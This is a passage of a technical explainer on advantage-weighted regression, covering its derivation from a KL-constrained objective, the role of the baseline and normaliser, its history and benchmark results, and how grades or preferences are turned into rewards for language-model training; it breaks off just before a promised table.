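# Advantage-weighted regression and learning from graded feedback

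## What the method does, and the terms it uses

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) is a method for training a model on recorded actions that carry scores. The model learns to imitate the recorded actions, and training gives more weight to actions the more they outperformed what was usual in the same situation. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) introduced AWR in *Advantage-Weighted Regression* as a modification of reward-weighted regression, which Peters and Schaal published in 2007. AWR belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, but both of its training steps are ordinary supervised learning, in which a model fits known targets. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) builds on AWR for physical robots, and *Learning to Fold* (2026) describes a prizewinning entry to a clothes-folding contest that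 relied on it. Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023) trained language models with a closely related method in *Leftover Lunch*.

### A record that nobody can extend

The practical problem is to learn from a fixed record of graded actions or answers when it is impossible to collect more. For example, a hospital may have years of records of treatments and outcomes, or a company may have a log of its chatbot's answers with users' ratings. *Critic Regularized Regression* (Wang, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) gives cost, safety and ethics as the reasons why a system often cannot learn by trial and error in healthcare, industrial control or robotics, even though large historical records exist in those fields.

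Learning from such a record alone is called *offline reinforcement learning*. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines the task as using a static set of transitions (state, action, next state, reward) to build the policy that collects the most reward when it is eventually run. The policy can't be run during training, which causes problems for many standard algorithms. These algorithms estimate how good each possible action would be and favour the one with the highest estimate. For actions missing from the record, the estimates are guesses, and there is no new experience to correct those that are too high. Wang and colleagues attribute the algorithms' frequent failures on fixed data to such over-optimistic estimates. AWR avoids the problem by training the policy only on actions in the record.

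AWR trains on every example in the record and gives each one a weight that depends on its grade. One alternative is to ignore the grades and imitate everything equally. This can work surprisingly well when experts produced the record, but it tends to fail when much of the record is poor or irrelevant. Another is to imitate only the best-graded examples, which raises the average quality of the training data but leaves less of it.

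Wang and colleagues write all of these as a single objective, which is to choose the policy π that maximises the average of f(s,a) · log π(a|s) over the record. Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s. Setting f to 1 everywhere gives plain imitation. Setting f to 1 for actions that did better than usual and 0 for the rest gives filtering. Making f rise smoothly with how much better than usual the action did gives weighting, and AWR uses an exponential for this.

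Their experiments compare the options directly on nine simulated control tasks with fixed data. Both ways of using the grades, filtering with a cut-off and weighting smoothly, had a higher average score than plain imitation on all nine. Filtering scored higher than weighting on six tasks and lower on three. On a walking task, imitation scored 417, filtering 936 and weighting 901. On a task where a simulated humanoid runs, imitation scored 382, filtering 412 and weighting 586.

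The evidence from language models is more limited. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) fine-tuned a coding model separately on two equally large samples of recorded work, one random and one with the highest predicted success. The model solved 46.6% of the 500 software-repair problems in SWE-bench Verified before fine-tuning, 46.2% after training on the random sample, and 47.8% after training on the selected one. The difference between the two samples is in the expected direction, but it is only eight problems, or 1.6 percentage points, and sampling error alone is about 2.2 points on each score. Epoch AI has since rated the benchmark as flawed (*SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026), so the result is only weak support for selecting training data by predicted success.

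### The terms

The definitions here use the example of a robot that folds shirts. The robot receives a reward of 1 if the shirt ends up folded and 0 if it does not.

The *state*, s, is the situation in which the robot chooses an action, here what its cameras show. A *policy*, π, gives each action a probability in each state. Suppose the shirt is lying flat and the policy gives gripping the collar a probability of 0.6 and gripping the hem a probability of 0.4.

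The *behaviour policy*, μ, is whatever produced the record. *Learning from the Test* (2026) lists random exploration, hand-written rules, expert demonstrations and previously trained agents as possible sources. A folding log, for example, might contain actions from three human operators and last year's model. Usually nobody knows the probabilities μ assigns to actions, and the record holds only samples from it.

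*Behaviour cloning* trains a policy to give high probability to the recorded actions, weighting them all equally. If operators gripped the collar in 70% of the recorded cases like this one, a well-fitted clone grips it about 70% of the time, whether or not that was a good idea. In language-model work, behaviour cloning is usually called supervised fine-tuning, which *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes as behaviour cloning on expert demonstrations.

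The *return* is the sum of the rewards that followed an action in the record. Most work discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, if the shirt ends up folded three steps after the grip and that earns a reward of 1, the grip's return is 0.9³, or about 0.73. A return comes from a single attempt, so it partly reflects luck.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the standard definitions of the next three terms, all of which are averages over many attempts. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state under a given policy. The *action value*, Q(s,a), is the expected return after taking action a in that state and then following the policy. If 80% of collar grips and 30% of hem grips lead to a folded shirt, the action values without discounting are 0.8 and 0.3. For a policy that grips the collar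 60% of the time and the hem 40%, the value of the state is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6.

The *advantage* is the difference between the two:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The collar grip has an advantage of +0.2 and the hem grip has an advantage of −0.3. In every state, advantages average to zero when weighted by how often the policy takes each action (0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0). An advantage therefore only measures how good an action is relative to the policy's average in that state. If the shirt is badly tangled and the state's value is 0.05, an action that succeeds one time in ten has a positive advantage even though it usually fails. The quantity subtracted to compute an advantage, V(s) or an estimate of it, is the *baseline*.

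A *critic* is a model trained to estimate Q or V, since neither appears in the record. *ARM* (2026) uses a learned estimate of the gain at each step as its critic, and trains a robot's policy on imperfect demonstrations of long manipulation tasks, weighted by that estimate.

The *KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution p is from another, q, as the sum over actions of p(a) · log(p(a)/q(a)). If training changes the probabilities of the robot's two actions from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence of the new policy from the old is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.4), about 0.23 with natural logarithms. The divergence of the old from the new is about 0.31, so the order matters. Peng and colleagues derive AWR by limiting the divergence of the trained policy from the behaviour policy.

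### A graded answer as a single step

A language model generates an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, but the grade usually applies to the whole answer. Murphy treats this case as a contextual bandit, a decision problem with one observed situation, one choice and one reward. The prompt is the only state, and the complete answer is the only action. Baheti and colleagues make the same assumption, which lets them use any existing classifier or scoring function that grades whole texts.

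Here there are no later rewards to sum or discount, so the return is just the grade. The value of a prompt is the average grade of the policy's answers to it. The advantage estimated from a single recorded grade is that grade minus this average.

The longer description, which treats each token as an action, agrees with the short one. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the reward is 0 until the last token, which receives the whole grade. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens, and a weight on the answer applies equally to every token in it. If a correct proof gets a high weight, any clumsy paragraph in it gets the same weight.

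The same shortcut works for records with many steps. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a controller for the software around a language-model agent, analyses each recorded run as a unit with one advantage. Behaviours that are more common in the better runs gain weight, even though no single step has a grade. This part of the analysis covers an idealised reweighting of the recorded runs, so the deployed controller's behaviour has to be tested separately.

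### Grades, demonstrations and preferences

Such records commonly come in three formats, which hold different amounts of information. A demonstration is a prompt with an expert's answer, a preference is a prompt with a better and a worse answer, and a graded example is a prompt with one answer and a number. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares the first two. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) notes that most data from user logs arrives as single answers rather than pairs. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a crude grade of 1 or 0.

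A demonstration has no score, so anyone who trains on it has to assume that the answer is worth copying, with nothing in the data to distinguish a mediocre answer from a superb one. Peng and colleagues make this distinction in their tests on fixed data, which includes the reward at each step as well as the states and actions that ordinary imitation learning uses.

A preference label records which of two responses is better, but not by how much. *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF* (2024) illustrates this with three answers to a question about what to wear with a strapless dress. A reward model scores the best answer slightly above one of the others and far above the other, yet both comparisons produce the same label, "response 1 is better". Methods that learn from pairs have the same limitation. Murphy says the main downside of direct preference optimisation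 (DPO), a widely used way of training language models on pairs, is that it can learn only from preference data.

Grades are not necessarily better to collect than pairwise comparisons. People find it easier to compare two answers than to score one, and two graders can rank every answer in the same order even if one of them never gives more than a 7. Comparisons can also be used to train a reward model, which then produces scores.

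### The procedure

With a fixed set of graded answers, the whole method fits in a few lines.

```
input: record D of (state s, action a, grade g), temperature β

1. scale the grades        for each example:  r = scale(g)
2. estimate the advantage  fit V(s) to the r's by least squares
                           for each example:  A = r - V(s)
3. compute the weight      for each example:  w = exp(A / β)
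4. fit the policy          choose π to maximise the sum of w · log π(a|s)

output: policy π
```

Scaling puts grades from different graders, tests or rubrics on one numerical scale. When a record has several rewarded steps, the method's second step uses the return instead of r. This step fits a least-squares regression of scores on states. The best possible fit is the average score in each state, which is what a baseline should be. In the third step, the temperature β sets how strongly the weights favour high advantages, and a larger β makes the weights more even. The last step is weighted behaviour cloning, which becomes ordinary behaviour cloning when every w equals 1.

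The original algorithm of Peng and colleagues has no scaling step, because its rewards came from a simulator. It runs in a loop. In each round, the current policy acts for a while, the algorithm adds the new experience to a store of earlier experience, and the two regressions run again on the store. To test the algorithm on fixed data, Peng and colleagues replaced the store with the record and collected no new experience, but changed nothing else. In those tests, AWR matched or beat the policies that had generated the data.

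The method imitates only actions already in the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Generative Trajectory Policies* (2025) describes this kind of weighted cloning as leaving the data unchanged and altering only how often each example effectively occurs. This keeps training away from unfamiliar actions, but it also limits how good the policy's actions can be. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists AWR among several methods that regress toward the recorded actions, and proposes regressing toward improved versions of them instead, so that the policy can select actions better than any in the data.

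All later calculations use the following example. A record holds one prompt and four answers, which a grader has marked 3, 5, 6 and 10. The grades are already on one scale, so the first step leaves them unchanged. The baseline is their mean, (3 + 5 + 6 + 10)/4 = 6, and subtracting it from each grade gives the advantages.

| Answer | Grade | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 3 | −3 |
| a₂ | 5 | −1 |
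| a₃ | 6 | 0 |
| a₄ | 10 | +4 |

Subtracting the mean grade of a group of answers to the same prompt is common in language-model training, and Murphy describes several variants. With this method, how harsh a grader is overall doesn't affect the advantages. If the same grader had marked every answer two points lower, the right-hand column would be the same. But four grades are a small sample for estimating what is usual for a prompt, and the 10 alone raises the mean from 4.67 to 6.

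A policy that imitates the four answers equally produces each a quarter of the time and gets an average grade of 6. A policy that imitates only a₄ averages 10 if that grade was correct, but its training depends on that single grade. Weighting by advantage gives an average between 6 and 10 for this prompt, depending on the function that turns the advantages −3, −1, 0 and +4 into weights.

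## Why the weights are exponential

Many rules would favour the better answers to the prompt with grades 3, 5, 6 and 10. AWR's rule, exp(A/β), comes from maximising expected advantage while staying within a set distance of the behaviour policy. Peng and colleagues set up and solve this problem, then fit a trainable policy to the solution. In the fitting step they drop a factor that varies from state to state, which is why the baseline has such a large effect in practice.

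### The problem

The aim is to improve on the behaviour policy μ, so the quantity to maximise is J(π) − J(μ), where J is a policy's expected return from the start of a run. An identity that Kakade and Langford published in 2002 expresses the difference through advantages:

J(π) − J(μ) = Σ_s d_π(s) Σ_a π(a|s) A(s,a)

Here A is the advantage under μ, and d_π(s) is how often π visits state s, with later visits discounted. The identity holds because a step's advantage is, on average, its reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. Adding these up along a run, with the usual discounting, cancels every value except the first, which leaves the run's return minus the starting state's value under μ.

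With a fixed record, nobody can run the new policy to see which states it reaches, so Peng and colleagues replace d_π with d_μ, the visit frequencies in the record. The replacement is accurate when π and μ are similar, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. If a new shirt-folding policy leaves many shirts tangled and the record contains few tangled shirts, the replacement objective gives those states little weight, even though the new policy will meet them often. Single graded answers avoid this problem because a policy's answers don't affect which prompts come in.

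To keep the replacement reasonable, Peng and colleagues limit how far π may move from μ:

```
maximise     Σ_s d_μ(s) Σ_a π(a|s) A(s,a)
subject to   Σ_s d_μ(s) KL(π(·|s) ‖ μ(·|s)) ≤ ε
             Σ_a π(a|s) = 1 in every state
```

The first constraint limits the average divergence over recorded states, so the policy may move far from μ in some states if it stays close in others. A separate limit in each state would be stricter, but Peng and colleagues consider it intractable. The order of the two policies in the divergence also matters. KL(π‖μ) is infinite if π gives any probability to an action that μ never takes, so the solution excludes such actions.

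### The solution

The standard way to solve a problem like this is to move the constraints into the objective, each with a multiplier that acts as a price. With β as the price of divergence and α_s as the multiplier for the sum in state s, the result (the *Lagrangian*) is

```
L = Σ_s d_μ(s) [ Σ_a π(a|s) A(s,a) − β KL(π(·|s) ‖ μ(·|s)) ]
    + βε + Σ_s α_s (1 − Σ_a π(a|s))
```

At the best policy, a tiny change in any one probability π(a|s) leaves L unchanged. The derivative of L with respect to π(a|s) must therefore be zero:

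d_μ(s) · [A(s,a) − β log π(a|s) + β log μ(a|s) − β] − α_s = 0

Solving for log π(a|s) gives

log π(a|s) = log μ(a|s) + A(s,a)/β − [1 + α_s/(β d_μ(s))]

The last bracket is the same for every action in the state, so all it does is make the probabilities sum to one. Taking exponentials of both sides, and writing Z(s) for the constant, gives the solution:

π*(a|s) = μ(a|s) · exp(A(s,a)/β) / Z(s), with Z(s) = Σ_a μ(a|s) · exp(A(s,a)/β)

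The exponential comes from the logarithm in the KL divergence. A limit on some other measure of distance would have produced a different function.

In the running example, each of the four answers makes up a quarter of the record, and the advantages are −3, −1, 0 and +4. At β = 2 the weights are 0.22, 0.61, 1 and 7.39. They add up to 9.22, and dividing each weight by that total gives the answer's share under π*.

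| | β → 0 | β = 2 | β = 4 | β → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a₁ (grade 3) | 0 | 0.024 | 0.095 | 0.25 |
| Share of a₂ (grade 5) | 0 | 0.066 | 0.157 | 0.25 |
| Share of a₃ (grade 6) | 0 | 0.108 | 0.201 | 0.25 |
| Share of a₄ (grade 10) | 1 | 0.802 | 0.547 | 0.25 |
| Average grade | 10 | 9.07 | 7.75 | 6 |
| KL(π*‖μ) | 1.39 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0 |

A filtering policy that keeps the top two answers and gives each a probability of one half has a divergence of 0.69 from the record and an average grade of 8. Exponential weights at β = 2 have almost the same divergence, 0.70, but an average grade of 9.07. No policy with that divergence does better on this prompt, assuming the grades are right.

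### The two limits of the temperature

As β grows, every weight approaches 1 and π* approaches μ, so the method becomes behaviour cloning. As β shrinks towards zero, all the probability moves to the best-scored action that μ takes in each state. In principle, the chosen limit ε determines β. In the example, a limit of 0.70 corresponds to β = 2. Earlier methods adjusted β during training to meet such a limit, but Peng and colleagues found that a fixed β also worked.

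β divides the advantage, so the two have the same units. If the grader switched from marks out of 10 to percentages, β would have to be ten times larger to give the same shares.

*Exponentially Weighted Imitation Learning for Batched Historical Data* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) tested several temperatures on a driving simulator. Its method, MARWIL, uses the same exponential weights, with advantages divided by a running estimate of their typical size. Half of the record came from a good rule-based driver and half from random actions. Plain imitation scored 2,710. Weighted imitation scored 5,583 at a temperature of 4, 6,832 at 2, 7,670 at 1.33 and 9,492 at 1. The paper reports one score per setting with no measure of spread, but one would expect a steady rise when half of the record is random. Scores were still rising at the lowest temperature tested, so the experiment doesn't show where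 sharper weights stop helping.

### From the ideal policy to a trainable one

The formula for π* gives a separate probability to every action in every state. A neural network has to produce all of these probabilities from one set of parameters, and it usually can't match them exactly. Peng and colleagues therefore look for the network π that minimises the average of KL(π*‖π) over the recorded states:

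KL(π*‖π) = Σ_a π*(a|s) log π*(a|s) − Σ_a π*(a|s) log π(a|s)

The first sum does not involve π, so minimising the divergence means maximising the second. Substituting the formula for π* turns that second sum into

(1/Z(s)) Σ_a μ(a|s) · exp(A(s,a)/β) · log π(a|s)

The record is a sample of actions taken by μ, so an average over the record estimates a sum weighted by μ(a|s). Training can therefore maximize the average of exp(A/β)/Z(s) · log π(a|s) over the record without knowing μ's probabilities. This is maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a model to examples, with each example weighted by exp(A/β)/Z(s).

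The arguments of the divergence are now in the reverse of their order in the constraint, because minimising KL(π‖π*) would mean sampling actions from the network itself, and many of those actions would have no score in the record.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues prove that π* is at least as good as μ from every state, provided the advantages are correct. Their proof requires only that the weight rise with the advantage, so it covers many functions besides the exponential. Their guarantee for a fitted network is weaker because it subtracts one term for the network's mismatch with π* and another for the change in which states the policy visits, and the resulting bound can be negative. The term for the change in states is zero for single graded answers.

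### What happens without Z(s)

AWR's actual training objective omits the factor 1/Z(s) and uses exp(A/β) alone as the weight. Since Z(s) is the average weight in state s, the omission multiplies that state's influence on training by Z(s).

This is harmless if the policy stores separate probabilities for each state. Multiplying a state's part of the objective by a positive constant doesn't change which probabilities maximise it, so the best fit is still π*. But in a neural network, the states share parameters, and improving the fit in one can worsen it in another. The compromise then favours states with a larger Z(s).

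Z(s) is never less than 1. The advantages in a state average to zero under μ, and the exponential curve bends upwards, so by Jensen's inequality the average of exp(A/β) is at least exp(0) = 1. Z(s) equals 1 only when every advantage is zero, and it grows as the advantages spread out. When the advantages are small compared with β, Z(s) is roughly 1 + Var(A)/(2β²), where Var(A) is their variance.

A second prompt has four answers with grades of 5, 6, 6 and 7. Its average grade is 6, the same as in the running example. At β = 2, Z is 2.30 for the running example and 1.06 for the second prompt, so the running example counts about 2.2 times as much in training. At β = 4, the ratio is only about 1.2.

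The extra emphasis is partly justified. The quantity β log Z(s) is π*'s gain in state s, which equals its expected advantage minus β times its divergence from μ. This gain is 3.07 − 2 × 0.70 = 1.67 for the first prompt and 0.12 for the second. If the grades are right, leaving out Z(s) therefore concentrates training on the prompts where the choice of answer matters most. But erratic grading can also produce a wide spread of grades, and the prompt then gets the same extra influence.

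Wang, Xiong and colleagues also drop the normaliser, and show that the result amounts to imitating π* under a different distribution of states. They call the difference slight, which is fair at high temperatures, but it can be considerable at lower ones, as with the factor of 2.2 above.

Z(s) is dropped because it is hard to estimate from a fixed record, as Wang, Novikov and colleagues point out. A robot's log rarely contains the same camera image twice, so most states have only one recorded action. The only available estimate of Z(s) is then that action's own weight, and dividing the weight by itself gives 1, which is plain imitation. A record with several answers to each prompt is easier to handle, because dividing each answer's weight by the average for its prompt gives every prompt the same total. In the running example at β = 2, this changes the weights to 0.10, 0.26, 0.43 and 3.21,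 which average 1.

### Why the baseline matters

Subtracting V(s) does not change π*. The weight exp((Q − V)/β) is exp(Q/β) divided by exp(V/β), and the divisor is the same for every action in the state, so it cancels when π* is normalized. Maximizing the improvement over μ instead of the expected return also leaves π* unchanged, because the two objectives differ only by the constant J(μ). Yet Peng and colleagues, who present the improvement objective as their main departure from earlier methods, report that subtracting V(s) greatly improves results.

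The missing Z(s) reconciles the two. Without a normaliser or a baseline, a state's influence is proportional to exp(V(s)/β) · Z(s), so high-value states dominate training. Suppose the answers to an easy prompt get grades of 8, 9, 9 and 10, and the answers to a hard prompt get 1, 1, 2 and 4. With β = 2 and no baseline, the worst answer to the easy prompt has a weight of exp(8/2), or 54.6, while the best answer to the hard prompt has a weight of exp(4/2), or 7.4. The network mostly learns to copy answers to the easy prompt, including the worst one. Subtracting each prompt's mean grade, 9 and 2, changes these weights to 0.61 and 2.72.

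Wang, Novikov and colleagues describe subtracting V(s) as an implicit, approximate normalisation of each state. Subtracting V(s) removes the factor exp(V(s)/β) and leaves the smaller distortion from Z(s). The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of V(s). If the estimate for one prompt is 2 points too low and β is 2, every answer to that prompt gets 2.7 times the weight it should.

When several policies produced the record, the correct baseline is the average of their values in each state, weighted by how often each policy visits it. Peng and colleagues show that a single regression of returns on states produces this average, so nobody has to label which policy took which action. Because the baseline is an average, whether an action counts as good depends on the rest of the data. An average operator's grip has a positive advantage in a log mostly from a poor robot, but a negative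 one in a log mostly from experts.

### Where the method came from

Fitting a policy to reward-weighted actions is an idea older than deep learning. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a procedure that Hinton had proposed in 1989, and gave conditions under which each update is guaranteed to increase the average return, even if it changes the parameters a lot. Their proof connects the procedure to expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between estimating unobserved quantities with the current model and refitting the model to those estimates. In the reinforcement-learning version, the reward is treated as a probability. One step reweights the actions by reward, and the other fits the policy to the reweighted actions.

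Peters and Schaal generalised this framework for robot control in *Reinforcement learning by reward-weighted regression for operational space control* (2007). They reduced learning from immediate rewards to a regression with reward-based weights, which gave the method its name. The name "advantage-weighted regression" is also older than AWR, since Neumann and Peters used it in 2008 for a different algorithm that weights the fitting of a Q function.

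Peters, Mülling and Altün published relative entropy policy search (REPS) in 2010. They derived exponential weights from a limit on divergence, and Peng and colleagues' derivation of AWR largely follows theirs. The limit in REPS applies to the joint distribution of states and actions, whereas the limit in AWR applies to the distribution of actions within each state. REPS also needs a separate and fairly complex optimisation to find its value function, while AWR uses least-squares regression on returns.

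MARWIL followed in 2018 and is the closest method to AWR when the data is fixed. Both estimate advantages from recorded returns and a fitted V(s), and both use an unnormalised exponential weight. Wang, Xiong and colleagues noted that MARWIL could also run repeatedly on data it had generated, but left this for later work. Peng and colleagues built AWR around that loop and added a store of past experience.

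### What repeating the procedure leads to

One round of reweighting moves the policy only part of the way towards the best action. When the procedure runs in a loop, each new policy becomes the behaviour policy for the next round. For one prompt with correct grades, n exact rounds at temperature β give the same policy as one round at β/n. For example, two rounds at β = 4 reproduce the β = 2 column of the table.

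Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) prove in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* that a related loop, reward-weighted regression, reaches an optimal policy when its weights are proportional to the return. Each round then multiplies an action's probability by Q(s,a)/V(s). Changing the policy this way in one state raises the expected return there by the variance of Q divided by V. In the running example, where the grades serve as Q, the variance is 6.5 and V is 6, so the average rises by 1.08, from 6 to 7.08. The policy keeps improving as long as the actions it takes differ in value.

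On this prompt, each round multiplies the probability of a₃ relative to a₄ by 6/10. After ten rounds a₄ has a share of about 0.99. Štrupl and colleagues prove that with finitely many states and actions, the gap to the best value eventually shrinks at least as fast as a quantity that loses a fixed fraction each round. Convergence can be slower with continuous actions.

The theorem assumes the following:

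- every reward is positive
- the starting policy gives every action some probability
- the action values are exact
- the policy can represent any set of probabilities
- each round uses only data from the current policy

AWR with a neural network breaks several of these assumptions because it estimates its values, shares parameters between states and reuses old data. Štrupl and colleagues also excluded transformations like AWR's exponential weights from their theorem, because applying an exponential to rewards that vary by chance can change which action has the highest average. When the dataset is fixed, there is also no repeated cycle of collecting data and retraining that could converge.

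A weakness of proportional weights is that they depend on where the scale starts. If the grader added 10 points to every grade, the ratio between the two best answers' grades would become 16/20, and a₄ would have only a 0.85 share after ten rounds. Štrupl and colleagues note that shifting rewards to make them positive can slow convergence in this way. With exponential weights, adding a constant to every grade doesn't change any answer's share.

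### The 2019 experiments

Peng and colleagues tested AWR on six simulated control tasks from OpenAI Gym, then a standard set of benchmarks. In most of them the policy moves a jointed body, such as a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid. Each round added about 2,000 samples to the store, which held the latest 50,000. They set the temperature to 0.05 and capped the weights at 20 on every task.

The table shows the average returns of the final policies for four of the seven algorithms compared, with the standard deviation across five random seeds. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) learns only from the current policy's data. SAC (soft actor-critic) also learns from old data and trains a critic to estimate the value of new actions.

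| Task | Reward-weighted regression | PPO | SAC | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 181 ± 19 | 1161 ± 389 | 5909 ± 371 | 5067 ± 256 |
| HalfCheetah | 1400 ± 370 | 4920 ± 429 | 9297 ± 1206 | 9136 ± 184 |
| Hopper | 605 ± 114 | 1391 ± 304 | 2769 ± 552 | 3405 ± 121 |
| Humanoid | 509 ± 18 | 695 ± 59 | 8048 ± 700 | 4996 ± 697 |
| LunarLander | 185 ± 23 | 121 ± 49 | – | 229 ± 2 |
| Walker2d | 406 ± 64 | 2617 ± 362 | 5805 ± 587 | 5813 ± 483 |

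AWR beat reward-weighted regression on all six tasks, usually by a wide margin. It scored higher than SAC on Hopper, about the same on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, somewhat lower on Ant and far lower on Humanoid, the hardest task. It also needed more experience than SAC to reach its final scores. The comparison doesn't include MPO, a 2018 method that also fits its policy by weighted regression, because Peng and colleagues could not find or write an implementation that matched MPO's published results.

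The gap between AWR and reward-weighted regression reflects several changes, so Peng and colleagues also removed AWR's components one at a time. Removing the baseline clearly hurt performance. Training only on the latest policy's data did too, although they suggest this may be due to overfitting on a smaller dataset. AWR also uses TD(λ), which mixes observed rewards with value estimates for later states. Replacing it with plain returns did less damage, and the algorithm stayed competitive on some tasks.

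They also varied the size of the store from 5,000 to 500,000 samples. Small stores made training unstable, and large ones made it steadier but sometimes slower. The derivation explains the slower progress, because the store serves as μ. Keeping more old data makes μ change more slowly, and the limit on the policy's divergence from μ then slows the policy too.

Reward-weighted regression's results varied more on a second group of tasks, in which simulated characters copy motion-capture recordings. It almost completely failed on a humanoid cartwheel, with a normalised return of 0.03 against AWR's 0.78, but it matched AWR on a trotting dog, where both scored 0.86. Peng and colleagues suggest that the dog's ordinary gaits are easier than the humanoid's acrobatics.

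In their tests on fixed data, AWR performed about as well as BCQ and BEAR, two methods designed for such data. Each dataset held a million steps from a policy that SAC had already trained. Most of the behaviour was competent, so this was a mild test of whether the weights can pick out good actions from poor data. A year later, Wang, Novikov and colleagues reported that advantages calculated from recorded returns, as in AWR and MARWIL, did not work well in many fixed-data settings. They estimated the advantage with a learned critic instead.

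## Turning grades into numerical rewards

The weight exp(A/β) treats equal differences in score as equal factors in odds. According to the formula for π*, the odds of answer a against answer b become

π*(a)/π*(b) = μ(a)/μ(b) · exp((r_a − r_b)/β)

where r is the scaled grade. At β = 2, one extra point multiplies the odds by 1.65, whether it separates a 3 from a 4 or a 9 from a 10. This makes sense if a point stands for the same amount of quality everywhere, as it does on an *interval scale*. Many grades only form an *ordinal scale*, on which higher is better but the gaps have no fixed size.

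Any increasing transformation preserves the order of the grades, but different transformations lead to different policies. In the running example, the grades of a₁, a₂, a₃ and a₄ are 3, 5, 6 and 10. With raw grades, the gap between a₃ and a₄ is twice the gap between a₁ and a₂. With the logarithms of the grades, the two gaps are equal, because 5/3 equals 10/6. No choice of β removes this difference between the scales. Logarithms with β = 1 reproduce the proportional weights of reward-weighted regression and give a₄ a share of 0.417. Whoever sets up the training has to decide which scale fits the grades.

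### What the grades measure

Star ratings are ordinal, so the step from four stars to five may not be as large as the step from one to two. A grader who uses the whole scale also has more influence on the weights than one who gives only threes and fours.

A program that fails one test in ten may be useless, even though its pass rate looks like a more objective grade. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) starts from the fraction of tests passed, while *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. At β = 0.25, passing all ten tests instead of nine multiplies a program's odds by 1.5 under the first rule and by 55 under the second.

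A rubric score is the sum of separate judgements, such as whether a medical answer names the right drug and whether it mentions side effects. A language model usually makes these judgements, or gives the answer a single mark out of 10. Reward models also produce a number for each answer, but what the number means depends on the model's training data. A model trained to predict ratings gives scores on the rating scale, while one trained on comparisons produces a different kind of score.

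Feng and colleagues compared several sources of grades by training two 8-billion-parameter models on a mixture of mathematics, code, translation and chat. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several new answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. The Llama model's average across the benchmarks was 37.8 before training, 39.9 after training on marks out of 10 from GPT-5, 33.6 with rewards chosen by hand for each task, and 23.5 with a single reward model. The Qwen model started at 29.1 and reached 45.9 with GPT-5's marks, 44.4 with the hand-chosen rewards and 29.3 with the reward model. GPT-5 also marked the translation and chat benchmarks, which may favour the model trained on its marks. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with numerical answers, the Llama model went from 60.5 to 72.0 with GPT-5's marks and to 11.3 with the reward model.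 GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of answers, so differences in units can't explain these gaps, but rescaling can't correct grades that reward the wrong thing.

### Scores from comparisons

The usual way to get scores from pairwise comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, which gives each answer a score and assumes that

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

Dividing this probability by the probability that b wins gives exp(r_a − r_b), and taking logarithms gives

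r_a − r_b = log [P(a beats b) / P(b beats a)]

The score of answer a minus the score of answer b is therefore the log-odds that people prefer a to b. If they prefer a 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 and the scores differ by log 4, or about 1.39. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change the differences or the probabilities, so comparisons determine the scores only up to an additive constant for each prompt.

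A reward model learns such scores by maximising the probability of the recorded choices, and can then score a single answer. For example, the production chatbot system in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) trains one Bradley-Terry model that scores each answer separately and another that takes two answers together as input, but uses only the first model's scores to guide reinforcement learning.

Log-odds work well with exponential weights. With log-odds as rewards, the formula for π* shows that training multiplies the policy's odds of producing a rather than b by the odds that a beats b, raised to the power 1/β. If a beats b 80% of the time, training multiplies the policy's odds by 4 at β = 1 and by 2 at β = 2.

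However, these scores measure how consistently people prefer an answer, not how much better it is. The difference in scores can be enormous if everyone prefers the version without a typo, but it is zero if people are evenly split between two very different pieces of advice.

The arbitrary constant does not affect π*, but it makes scores hard to compare across prompts. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that one Bradley-Terry model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65 on a benchmark, whereas models trained on ratings mostly stayed within the 0 to 4 range of their training data. A fixed cut-off such as "keep everything above 3" makes sense only for scores from the models trained on ratings.

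Comparing every pair directly also requires many more judgments as the number of answers grows. Sixteen answers need 120 comparisons but only 16 separate scores. *Think Before You Score* (2026), which is about judging generated images, also reports that the smaller judge models it tested often gave contradictory judgments when the two candidates swapped places. To avoid this, it trains a reward model on preferences but has the model score each image separately.

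### Z-scores within a prompt

A single β can suit rewards in different units only if they are first put on the same scale. A common way to do this is to convert each grade to a z-score by subtracting the mean grade of the prompt's answers and dividing by the standard deviation of those grades, as standard GRPO does. The z-scores are the same whether the grader marks out of 10 or out of 100.

In the running example, σ is 2.55 and the z-scores are −1.18, −0.39, 0 and 1.57. With β = 1, the four answers get shares of 0.045, 0.100, 0.147 and 0.708. Raw grades with β = 2.55 give the same shares, because dividing the advantage by σ has the same effect as multiplying β by σ. Using z-scores therefore gives each prompt its own temperature, which is lower when its answers' grades are closer together.

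The table shows the best answer's share for three prompts. It also includes quantiles, which replace each grade with the fraction of the prompt's answers that score no higher.

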